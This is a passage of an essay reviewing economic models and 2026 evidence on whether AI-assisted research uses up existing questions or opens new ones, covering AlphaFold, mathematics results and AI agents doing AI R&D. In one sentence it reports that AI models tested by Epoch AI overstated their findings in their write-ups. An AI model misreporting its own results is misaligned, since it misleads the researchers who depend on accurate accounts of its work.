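These studies count the combinations that people chose to develop, so they provide little information about the rest. A typical drug contains roughly five functional groups. Teng's 1,044 groups allow about 10 trillion different sets of five, and firms patented fewer than 14,000 drugs. But the number of possible combinations is a poor measure of opportunity if nearly all of them are worthless. When Paul Romer presented calculations of this kind at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked,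 "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" Growiec and Schumacher make the same objection when they quote Poincaré on useless combinations.

But even a tiny usable share can be enough if there are many combinations. Whether it is enough depends on how quickly that share falls as knowledge grows. In the model with pairs, each new idea uses up one usable pair and can combine with each of the A known ideas, which gives three possibilities.

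| Share of new pairs that are usable | Usable pairs that each new idea opens up | Opportunity ratio in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | A/100, which keeps rising | Rises without limit |
| 3/A | 3 | Settles at 2, as in the urn |
| Falls faster than 1/A | Eventually fewer than 1 | Falls |

Opportunity grows faster than knowledge only if the usable share of combinations falls more slowly than 1/A. None of these studies measures that share, so the combinatorial argument doesn't establish that opportunity grows faster.

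Defenders of the combinatorial view reply that researchers don't have to test useless combinations. Poincaré wrote that sterile combinations "do not even present themselves to the mind of the inventor". Medicinal chemists often keep the core of a molecule fixed and swap the groups attached to it, using what they know about similar molecules to predict which changes will work.

Researchers can get many more ideas from a limited number of tests if they get better at choosing which combinations to test. Suppose one combination in 1,000 works, and researchers learn to rule out 90 percent of the failures without testing them or losing any of the successes. About one test in 101 then succeeds, so the same number of tests yields nearly ten times as many ideas, even though the number of usable combinations has not changed.

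Testing combinations faster helps far less if researchers don't also get better at choosing which ones to test. With 266 ingredients, there are about as many possible combinations as atoms in the observable universe. A millionfold increase in speed, whether from AI or anything else, would let researchers test every combination of only about 20 more ingredients. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume that people get worse at sorting through combinations as the number of combinations grows, and in their model growth slows but never stops.

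The main difference between Olsson's model and the combinatorial view is that Olsson's treats opportunity as scarce, while the combinatorial view treats the ability to select good combinations as scarce. In Olsson's model, opportunity is like a renewable resource, and researchers who could recognise every good idea at once would soon use it all up. On the combinatorial view, everything they found would become an ingredient for something else, so opportunity would remain abundant. If good ideas became much easier to identify, Olsson's model would therefore produce a burst of results and then very few, unless new discoveries arrived from outside. Weitzman's would keep producing more ideas as long as the usable share of combinations did not fall.

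## Models of whether AI fills gaps or opens new ground

AI could favour research that uses up reachable ideas or research that brings new ones within reach. Economists usually model this as a researcher's choice between working close to existing knowledge and working further from it.

### How far a researcher should step

*A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) places all questions on a line. Each question has a numerical answer, and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) builds on this model and gives the example of drug doses. Someone who knows a drug's effects at 10 and 50 milligrams can make a fair guess about 30 milligrams, but only a poor one about 100. Testing the drug at 30 milligrams deepens knowledge, and testing it at 100 expands it.

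The answers follow a random path along the line. Beyond the last known answer, uncertainty (the variance of the best guess) equals the distance from that answer. Inside a gap of width X between two known answers, uncertainty is d(X − d)/X at distance d from one end. As in Garfagnini and Strulovici's model, uncertainty is greatest in the middle of the gap, where it equals X/4.

Let one unit be the distance beyond the last known answer at which a guess becomes too unreliable to act on. A perfect answer is worth 1, a guess is worth 1 minus its uncertainty, and a guess too unreliable to use is worth nothing. Adding up these values across a gap up to 4 units wide gives:

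value of a gap = X − X²/6

The value peaks at 1.5 when the gap is 3 units wide. A shorter step outward covers fewer questions, and a longer one leaves guesses about the middle of the gap too vague.

Carnehl and Schneider assume that researchers' rewards depend on how much a discovery immediately improves other people's decisions. Steps of more than 3 units are therefore unattractive to researchers. The discovery is worth less at first, and the answer is harder to find because more answers are plausible. When research is costly, researchers take steps of between 2 and 3 units and never go back to fill gaps of this size. For example, when research is free, filling a gap is more rewarding than stepping outward only if the gap is wider than about 4.3 units. Knowledge therefore grows outward in equal steps.

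A much longer step, which Carnehl and Schneider call a moonshot, leaves a gap wide enough for the next researcher to fill. The table compares a 3-unit step with a moonshot, using their formulas and the research cost in their example.

| First discovery | Value at once | Next researcher's target | Chance of success | Total value after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units out | 1.50 | 2.1 units further out | 36% | 2.86 |
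| 6 units out | 1.15 | Middle of the gap | 54% | 3.00 |

The moonshot is worth nearly a quarter less at first. But it leaves the next researcher a question between two known answers, which is easier to answer than one beyond the frontier and worth more. After the second attempt, the expected value of knowledge is 2.16 with the moonshot and 1.99 without it.

Moonshots are worthwhile only for a patient funder, and only when research costs are intermediate. If research were free, every researcher would take 3-unit steps and succeed, so two ordinary steps would also be worth 3.00. If research were very expensive, the second researcher would probably fail either way, and the funder would do better to choose the most valuable immediate step. A moonshot too far from existing knowledge isn't worthwhile either, because it gives later researchers little guidance.

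The model probably exaggerates the benefit of moonshots in preventing failure. Its researchers do not learn from failed attempts, so after one failure everyone else repeats the same attempt and progress stops permanently. Real researchers could try a different question.

There is some evidence that rewards affect how far researchers go beyond existing knowledge. Carnehl and Schneider cite a study of structural biology in which research consortia made discoveries that were more novel but less immediately valuable than those of university researchers. This fits the model, because the consortia were under less pressure to publish, but they may also have differed in other ways.

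### AI that answers questions between known points

Gans adds an AI tool that perfectly answers every question between two known answers, as long as the gap is no wider than the tool's range. The tool doesn't help in wider gaps or beyond the last known answer. A step within the tool's range is therefore worth its full length, because the tool can answer every question in the new gap. A longer step is worth only what it would have been without AI.

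If research is free, scientists respond as follows.

| AI's range | Step scientists choose | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 units | 1.5 |
| 1 unit | 3 units | 1.5 |
| 2 units | 2 units | 2 |
| 4 units | 4 units | 4 |

Scientists ignore AI with a range below 1.5 units. If its range is between 1.5 and 3 units, they shorten their steps to match it, which Gans calls "working to the AI", and research becomes less novel. Each discovery is worth more than before, so the shorter steps are not a loss in themselves. Research becomes more novel than it was without AI only when the range exceeds 3 units, the length of an ordinary step.

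Gans concludes that the middle case disappears when research is costly enough, but the model's payoffs imply that it exists at every research cost. If the AI's range exactly equals the ordinary step, scientists can take the same step as before at the same cost, and the discovery is worth more. Shortening the step a little must therefore also be worthwhile when the AI's range is slightly smaller. In this model, then, moderately capable AI can make research less novel in any field, however expensive the research is.

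Gans also overstates how much AI rewards scientists for filling gaps. Suppose a gap is 3 units wide and the AI's range is 2. A discovery in the middle creates two gaps of 1.5 units, and the AI can then answer every question in both. Gans counts this as a gain of 3, but people's guesses about those questions were already worth 1.5. The discovery therefore adds only 1.5, less than the 2 added by a 2-unit step outward.

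The correction changes which kind of research AI encourages. By Gans's calculation, if research were free, scientists would go back and fill the old gaps first. With the correct gain, they would keep moving outward into new areas, both when research is free and at the research cost in the moonshot example, because filling a gap the AI can already bridge adds nothing.

These results concern AI that helps people apply knowledge. In another version of the paper, Gans also considers AI that helps scientists do research, which makes work in established areas easier and pushes scientists towards filling gaps. AI's overall effect on novelty therefore depends partly on who uses it.

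Both versions assume that AI can only fill gaps between known answers. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) instead consider AI that can create new knowledge. They find that as long as people with this ability are scarce, those people should work mainly near the boundaries of a field, not at the midpoints between known answers. If such AI were plentiful, that allocation would change.

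### Coverage, accuracy and growth

It is also a strong assumption that AI answers every question within a fixed range perfectly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses the same random path to study why AI performs well on some questions and badly on others. Gans's *Growth in AI Knowledge* (2025) models the whole economy and considers both coverage, meaning how wide a gap the AI can span, and accuracy. The trade-off is between a system that answers more questions and one that answers fewer questions more reliably.

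Two abstracts of this paper are in circulation. In both, AI encourages incremental research when its coverage is limited and exploration when its coverage is broad, but the two abstracts give opposite results for growth.

According to the abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) website, AI with limited coverage makes knowledge denser, which raises growth if ideas are getting harder to find. AI with broad coverage makes knowledge sparser and slows growth, even though it directly raises productivity. In the abstract on IDEAS, an index of economics papers, Gans instead finds that exploration speeds up long-run growth and that limited coverage holds back new ideas.

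The NBER abstract is probably the current one, because the October 2026 version of *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises the result in the same way. The slowdown depends on research being more productive where known answers lie close together. If that is true, scientists who use AI to take longer steps make research harder for those who follow. The NBER abstract suggests that a monopoly supplier of AI could make people better off by restricting its use. The reversal between the two abstracts is a good reason not to assume that more exploratory research means faster growth.

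### When rivals replace an innovation sooner

*Bridging Distant Ideas* adds competition between firms. Each firm combines two ideas and chooses how far apart they are. Combinations of distant ideas succeed less often but add more to knowledge. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until another firm's innovation replaces its own. Each firm therefore chooses the distance that maximizes the product of the chance of success, the size of the improvement and the expected value of the monopoly.

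In this model, AI takes over a share of research tasks. It raises the chance of success for every combination, but proportionally more for distant ones, which encourages firms to try more distant combinations.

Competition can reverse this effect. A distant combination opens up more opportunities for later research, which attract more firms, so a rival replaces the innovation sooner. AI strengthens this threat because it also makes rivals' research faster and cheaper. Automating more tasks can therefore lead firms to choose closer combinations, but only because distant ones create more opportunities for competitors.

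The paper simulates the model with two sets of parameters. In the alternative set, a distant innovation adds more to knowledge and opens more opportunities, and extra firms interfere with each other less. The distances in the table come from solving the paper's equations with its parameter values.

| | Baseline parameters | Alternative parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Distance without automation | 0.099 | 0.098 |
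| Distance at its peak | 0.193 | 0.152 |
| Share of tasks automated at that peak | About 80% | About 25% |
| Distance as automation nears 100% | 0.191 | 0.036 |
| Growth of knowledge | Keeps rising | Peaks at about 70% automated |

With the baseline parameters, AI nearly doubles the distance, which later falls by only about 1 percent. With the alternative parameters, the distance eventually falls to about a quarter of its peak, well below its level without AI. Knowledge growth keeps rising for a while after the distance starts to fall, because discoveries become more frequent even though each one adds less.

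The parameters are illustrative, not estimated from data, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The simulations mainly show that the reversal can be negligible or severe, depending on how strongly one firm's discovery helps its rivals. The mechanism depends on monopoly profits, so it applies less to universities than to firms.

Firms in this model choose distances that are shorter than would be best for society, at least when a typical discovery raises the knowledge stock by less than about 172 percent. Researchers in Carnehl and Schneider's model also take steps that are too short, because they ignore the benefits to later researchers, whereas the firms in this model have a reason to avoid creating such benefits. Longer patents might encourage firms to reach further, but wouldn't necessarily help researchers who are rewarded for the immediate use of their findings.

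### AI as prediction among combinations

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, treat AI as a tool for predicting which combinations of ideas will be valuable. They assume a researcher can use A^φ of the A known ideas, where φ is between 0 and 1. The share a researcher can use falls as knowledge grows, which represents the burden of knowledge. With 10,000 known ideas and φ = 0.5, a researcher can use 100 ideas, which allow 2^100 combinations.

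If Z is the number of combinations, a researcher's discoveries are proportional to:

(Z^θ − 1)/θ

The exponent θ (theta) represents how well researchers can search through combinations. As θ approaches zero, the expression becomes the logarithm of Z, and this logarithm is proportional to the number of accessible ideas. This gives Jones's idea production function, with the access exponent φ as the usual spillover exponent. An explosion of possible combinations can therefore produce the same growth as in Jones's model if researchers are poor at searching through them.

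AI can raise either exponent. BenchSci, for example, uses AI to extract information about reagents from millions of scientific papers, which gives researchers access to more existing knowledge. Atomwise uses AI to predict which molecules could become safe and effective drugs, which improves the search. The next table shows the value of the expression for different levels of access and search ability.

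| Search exponent θ | 100 accessible ideas | 200 accessible ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 139 |
| 0.05 | 620 | 20,460 |

Doubling the number of accessible ideas doubles discoveries when θ = 0 and multiplies them by 33 when θ = 0.05. Better access alone lets researchers find more ideas, and better prediction makes each further gain in access much more valuable. Assuming a constant θ above zero is very optimistic, though, because it means researchers keep up with an exponentially growing number of combinations.

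The model does not separate filling gaps from opening new ground. AI that finds more good combinations also creates more opportunities, as new ideas do in Weitzman's model.

Prediction works only if past results contain information about untried combinations. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that AI would not help if the value of every idea were an independent random draw, as in Kortum's model. Testing capacity would then limit progress. If similar ideas tend to have similar values, as in Carnehl and Schneider's model, AI can rule out many options before anyone tests them.

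### An agent that takes everything within reach

In the models discussed so far, AI assists people. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, consider AI agents that independently research ways to improve AI systems. The model represents these improvements as apples on a tree. People can pick any apple, but an agent can pick only those below a certain height.

Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach. Suppose that spending H on people and M on agents finds apples at rates a and b per unit of spending. The share left on the tree is:

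h × e^−(aH + bM) + (1 − h) × e^−(aH)

Only spending on people reduces the second term. For example, suppose agents can reach half the apples and search four times as fast per dollar as people do (a = 1, b = 4). The tree then looks like this after spending only on people or only on agents.

| Spending | Apples left by people alone | Apples left by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 57% |
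| 1 | 37% | 51% |
| 2 | 14% | 50% |

The agent gets ahead at first, but people overtake it. Doubling the agent's budget from 1 to 2 lets it pick less than another 1 percent of the original apples, because it has already picked nearly everything it can reach. The best plan is to spend about the first 0.27 on agents and the rest on people.

When people take over from the agent, each dollar they spend removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it would have without the agent. The agent therefore produces a jump in progress but no lasting increase in the rate of progress. A stronger model can reach higher apples and produce another jump.

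Two trees with the same number of apples left can also offer an agent very different opportunities. Many low apples may remain if people did the picking, but almost none if an agent did. A single measure of opportunity such as B would not capture this difference, so it could not predict how much another run of the agent would find.

A public contest to speed up the training of a small language model illustrates the difference between ideas that are hard to reach and ideas that are easy to reach. One human contribution, a new optimisation method called Muon, reduced training time by 21 percent. Two improvements from AI systems, including replacing slow code with faster library functions, reduced it by about 1 percent each.

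The research organisation METR (2026) measures agents by the budget at which they and people make equal progress. It reports that agents do better than people below that budget and worse above it, and expects the budget to be smaller on problems where other agents have already made improvements. Cunningham (2026) observes in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all, as the model assumes.

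This evidence supports the claim that an agent's returns fall quickly, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Cunningham and Shetty give two loose estimates of what agents could contribute in March 2026: the equivalent of a week of professional work in one passage, and about a month in another. Such estimates go out of date quickly because each stronger model can reach a higher limit.

The model also leaves out new apples, the further work that discoveries create. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries give agents more to do, which is one reason they expect actual progress to look smoother than a series of jumps. If people regularly opened up new areas, even an agent that could do only easy work would continue to be useful. Agents could also sustain progress without people if the improvement from each generation to the next kept growing, but that depends on how many improvements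 remain within reach.

### What the models imply for the opportunity ratio

None of these models contains the opportunity ratio B/A, so the translations below are interpretations, not results from the papers. For the models that place questions on a line, let A be the number of questions that researchers have answered and B the total width of the gaps between them. B/A is then roughly the average width of a gap. AI's answers don't count as knowledge here, because if they did, the ratio would fall to zero wherever AI could bridge every gap.

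| Model | Interpretation in terms of the opportunity ratio |
|---|---|
| Carnehl and Schneider | Equal steps keep the ratio roughly constant, while a moonshot raises it until later researchers fill the gap. |
| Gans, *A Quest for AI Knowledge* | Moderately capable AI lowers the ratio by shortening steps, and highly capable AI raises it by lengthening them. |
| Gans, *Growth in AI Knowledge* | Broad coverage raises the ratio, but in the NBER version it also slows growth. |
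| *Bridging Distant Ideas* | AI increases the opportunity that each discovery creates until the threat from rivals leads firms to choose closer combinations. |
| Agrawal and colleagues, *Finding Needles in Haystacks* | AI uses up good combinations faster, but the ratio can still rise because each new idea adds more combinations. |
| Cunningham and Shetty | Each agent lowers the ratio by picking what it can reach, and nothing in the model raises it again. |

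## What AI-assisted research has done so far

Research uses up opportunities when it answers an existing question or refines an existing method, and creates them when it produces a question, tool or field that other people then work on. One result can do both, but the second effect takes longer to see. A proof settles an old problem on the day it appears, but people can tell whether it led to new work only after others have had time to build on it. Early evidence will therefore tend to make AI look better at answering existing questions than at starting new lines of research.

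Counting theorems or papers can also miss the work that others build on. David Bessis, a former academic mathematician, recalls in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that his second-best theorem took only a few pages to prove once he had the right preliminaries. The preliminaries may have been the more useful contribution, but a count would include only the theorem.

### Whether AI narrows the range of topics

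The broadest evidence comes from 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. They identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 percent of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they could not fully establish that AI caused it.

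Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers with similar content lie close together. In samples of AI papers and other papers, they measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers. AI papers were also more concentrated on particular problems, mainly in areas with plenty of data.

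AI papers cover a slightly narrower range of topics than other papers do, but adding them to the literature can't reduce the range that the others cover. Science as a whole would narrow only if AI drew scientists away from topics they would otherwise have studied, which this comparison doesn't measure.

The study's evidence on later work bears more directly on opportunity. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Researchers in a young field usually cite each other heavily, so Hao and colleagues conclude that AI seems to be used to automate established fields rather than to explore new ones. But the papers citing an AI paper also covered a 3.46 percent wider range than those citing a non-AI paper.

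A general-purpose tool would produce the same citation pattern. If a malaria researcher and a cancer researcher both use one program to analyse images, they have little reason to cite each other, even if the program has made new work possible in both fields. The citation data can't show whether AI is such a tool or a popular topic that leads to no further progress. Most of the papers also predate large language models, and the study leaves out mathematics and computer science, where AI has recently had its most striking results.

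### AlphaFold and neglected proteins

AlphaFold2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) used this release as a natural experiment. About 8 percent of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a curated database already had a structure determined by experiment, so a prediction added little for them. For the rest, the prediction was new information. Hill and Stein compared how the number of papers about each group changed between 2017 and 2024, excluding papers that determined structures.

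Research on solved and unsolved proteins followed similar trends before the release. Afterwards, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on the solved ones, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. Solved proteins had previously attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so the increase started from a low base. If an unsolved protein had a tenth as many papers as a solved one, a 25 percent relative rise would bring that to an eighth.

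Experiments to determine protein structures continued at almost the same rate after AlphaFold2 was released. AlphaFold2 gave experimenters a starting template for proteins that did not resemble any with a known shape. By the end of the period, more than half of the experimental structures of such proteins had started from an AlphaFold prediction, counting only structures that used a template and named its source.

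It is unclear how much of the shift AlphaFold2 caused. Only about 2 percent of protein papers in 2024 cited one of its three main papers, far less than the estimated rise. But papers on unsolved proteins cited them about 50 percent more often than papers on solved proteins did, and many scientists may use the predictions without citing the papers. Something else that favoured unsolved proteins after 2021 could still explain part of the shift.

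Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, examined 245,396 experimental protein structures and counted how many were for proteins unlike any already studied. Before AlphaFold2's release, the share of these novel proteins fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. It then stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold2 and in proteins for which it made high-confidence predictions. Papers that didn't cite it showed no clear break in the trend.

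Sun and colleagues suggest that an AI tool encourages novel research when it proportionally improves the odds of success most where people know least. Suppose a tool raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent for a familiar protein and from 5 to 10 percent for an unfamiliar one. If the two projects cost the same and looked equally worthwhile before, the unfamiliar one now looks better because its chance of success has doubled. A tool that works well only near existing data makes familiar projects more attractive instead. This could explain why AI papers in general cluster around familiar problems while AlphaFold2 led researchers to neglected ones.

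AlphaFold2 is the best-documented case of AI opening up new research. It largely solved the old problem of predicting a protein's shape, and researchers then studied proteins they had neglected. But Hill and Stein found no shift in published early-stage drug research towards proteins whose structures had been unsolved, although their estimates are noisy and companies keep many results private. Because people designed AlphaFold2, it shows what an AI tool can do for later research, but not whether AI could invent such a tool.

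### Where discovery has sped up

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked across fields for a change around January 2026 in the total rate of discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI. It found a sharp acceleration in software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear change in the public record of algorithmic optimisation.

| Measure | Earlier pace | 2026 |
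|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Combinatorics preprints | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | No acceleration |

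Finding software vulnerabilities is close to a pure case of using up opportunities, because the software already exists and each flaw that someone finds and fixes leaves one fewer. Of the 15 cURL flaws that showed signs of AI involvement, 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. This fits the idea that AI finds the easier flaws first, though AI may also search more thoroughly than people do and report minor flaws they would have ignored. If AI is using up a fixed stock of flaws, reports about unchanged code should eventually peak and fall, but the counts were still rising in August.

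*How much has discovery accelerated?* tracked seven long-running series of optimisation results, including data compression, chess software and the time needed to train small AI models. In one contest, AI set a record by cutting a training time of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent, but people had earlier made improvements as large. AI also contributed a fairly small share of the progress in the language-model contest that produced the Muon optimiser.

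One possible reason is that people had already worked on these targets for years and made the easy improvements. Another is that researchers have spent far more money on using AI to find vulnerabilities. AI companies may also be keeping their best optimisations secret. A later METR report on Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, so the public record probably leaves out a lot.

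### Open problems in mathematics

The August comparison described its evidence on mathematics as weak. It relied partly on a few famous lists of open problems, and AI had helped solve three of the listed problems in 2026. Far more results followed in the autumn.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a full year was four, so the recent pace is about 16 times that record. The Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers, fell on 20 November to an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models.

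djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. These can settle a question without supplying a method that others can use elsewhere, although some lead to new theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples, or 21 percent, in OpenAI's release of 6 October, which covered 372 open problems.

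That doesn't tell us whether the proofs contain new ideas. Some clearly use old ideas in new places. Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a technique of his own in two of OpenAI's solutions. The technique replaces a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer wrote that the two problems "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions deeply creative. In Olsson's terms this is still incremental research because it combines known ideas, though few people would have thought to combine them.

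Some of the results have already helped produce others. One of OpenAI's papers gives a proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Four papers in the release also cite its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. This is direct evidence that AI results bring further results within reach, though so far most of it comes from one company's AI building on its own work.

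How much people can build on these results depends partly on whether they understand them. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas if they understood them. Understanding can take years even when humans wrote the proof. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls that as a student he checked every step of an important proof without grasping its intuition, and understood the result only years later, after helping to write a different proof. AI may shorten this delay by explaining difficult steps, and Aaronson notes that people could also leave it to AI to understand and apply the ideas.

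### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result from October 2026 shows how answering one question can reopen others. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition has three parts, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and holds if at least one part does. With n variables there are 2^n combinations of values, so trying them all soon becomes impractical as n grows.

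In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Better algorithms might reduce the exponent, but it would never fall below cn.

OpenAI's AI found an algorithm without such a limit. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the main part of its running time is 2 raised to a power proportional to:

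n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the fraction is 1 for 65,536 variables, which is no better than trying every choice, and falls to a half only at about 10^77 variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use. METR's optimisation series mostly measure practical speed, so they would not capture a result like this.

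The refutation matters more for theory, because researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems were hard. One example is finding k people in a group of n who all know each other. Checking every set of k people takes roughly n^k steps, and a theorem shows that if ETH is true, no method can have an exponent that grows much more slowly than k. The theorem is still valid, but because ETH is false, it no longer gives a reason to believe the problem is hard. A much faster method may exist, and researchers who were deterred by ETH can start looking for one.

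In Growiec and Schumacher's two-stock model, the refutation adds a known idea and increases opportunity. Researchers also lost some of what they had thought they knew, which the model leaves out because knowledge in it never shrinks.

Proving a widely used assumption settles many questions at once, although the method of proof may open others. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a proof of the hypothesis makes all of them unconditional.

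Within days of the refutation, Anthropic had released its own proof, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler one, and Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed a consequence for machines that can guess. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) presented another simplification a month later. Most of this work proves the same statement again, which makes the ideas easier to reuse. Only the consequence for guessing machines goes beyond the original question. It will take longer to see whether researchers find the faster algorithms that ETH had seemed to rule out.

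### Inventing new methods

New methods often bring further ideas within reach, so it matters whether AI can invent them. The research organisation Epoch AI tested this by asking AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper, which the agents had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best result, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of that technique's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups.

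The test is strict because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked well enough to publish, and most human attempts to invent a training technique probably achieve much less. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same brief and computing budget. The test also covers only one method, and stronger models have appeared since. Two newer models did better without fully matching the human result, but they had already been exposed to the technique, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

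A smaller study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reached a similar conclusion. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Agents do much better when they can check each attempt against a clear score. The LessWrong version of Cunningham and Shetty's essay, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, describes an AI system that beat the best human versions of a piece of graphics-chip code by more than 15 percent. The system was clearly tuning a known method; the engineers who had set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

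Fortnow still believes that P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. This is an informed guess, but Fortnow has underestimated AI before. In 2022 Fortnow thought it would be a long time before AI could fill in the details of a human proof, and within five years AI was finding proofs itself.

### Whether new questions replace the old ones

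The evidence from mathematics has a serious selection problem. Famous open problems are a backlog of questions that people stated precisely years ago and have tracked since, which makes them the easiest to give to an AI and the easiest to count afterwards. A list from 1900 or 1998 can only get shorter, so progress on it doesn't show what is happening to the supply of new questions.

The problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős are the clearest case. They were the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes up to summer 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains an online list of the problems, hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult ones. Of the 1,221 problems on the list, 593 are still completely open, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

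Attention to a list can also speed up progress on it. In METR's data, the rate at which problems were solved rose in 2024, before the surge in AI solutions, and METR has no good explanation for the earlier rise. Quanta Magazine points out that some changes on the list also came from people rediscovering old solutions.

We can't settle the question by counting solved problems. Suppose researchers in a field have answered 400 questions and 100 remain open, so the opportunity ratio is 0.25. If AI then answers 32 of the open questions, the new ratio depends on how many new questions each answer raises.

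| New questions per answer | Open questions afterwards | Opportunity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.23 |
| 1.25 | 108 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 132 | 0.31 |

The count of solved problems would be 32 in every row. As in the two-stock model, one new question per answer isn't enough to keep the ratio steady. The example treats all questions as equally valuable, but real questions differ in value.

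The most useful later evidence would be how much follow-on work each AI result leads to, compared with human results of similar prominence. Leech and colleagues already ask whether major results in OpenAI's release enable follow-ups. A proper count would exclude papers that only check or simplify the original proof.

Researchers would need to count new questions as they appear, not just the number open at a given moment, because AI may answer a new question within days of someone posing it. The number of open questions could then stay small even while AI results were raising many new ones, and a yearly survey would give the false impression that the field was running out of questions.

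An experiment could avoid some of these difficulties by holding the AI's ability fixed. Of the approximately 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model, roughly 3,600 remained after the October release of 372 solutions. Researchers could give those remaining problems twice to a model trained before the release, once with access to the solutions and once without. If the model solved many more problems with access, the solutions would have brought those additional problems within its reach. If access made almost no difference, the solutions would have done little to make the remaining problems solvable, at least for that model.

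## When automated research could sustain growth

So far, AI has clearly sped up work on existing questions, but the evidence that it opens new ones is weaker. The two-stock model of knowledge and opportunity can show what would happen if this continued, provided it is changed to let the inputs to incremental and radical research grow at different rates. Growiec and Schumacher let both grow at the same rate as the population, but machines could speed up one kind of research far more than the other. The results in the next two subsections are derived from their equations but do not appear in their paper.

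### Speeding up one kind of research

Let the input to incremental research grow at rate x and the input to radical research at rate y. As before, β is the exponent on research input, μ is how strongly opportunity helps incremental research, and ν is how strongly knowledge helps radical research.

As in the original model, radical research sets the pace when incremental researchers use up opportunity almost as fast as it appears. Its yearly output grows at βy + ν · gA, where gA is the growth rate of knowledge. In the long run this must equal gA itself, which gives:

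gA = βy / (1 − ν)

The rate x no longer appears in the expression. This case applies when x(1 − ν) is larger than y(1 − μ). The opportunity ratio B/A then falls.

If x(1 − ν) is smaller than y(1 − μ), radical research creates opportunity faster than incremental researchers can use it. The ratio rises, and growth depends on both inputs:

gA = β(x + μy) / (1 − μν)

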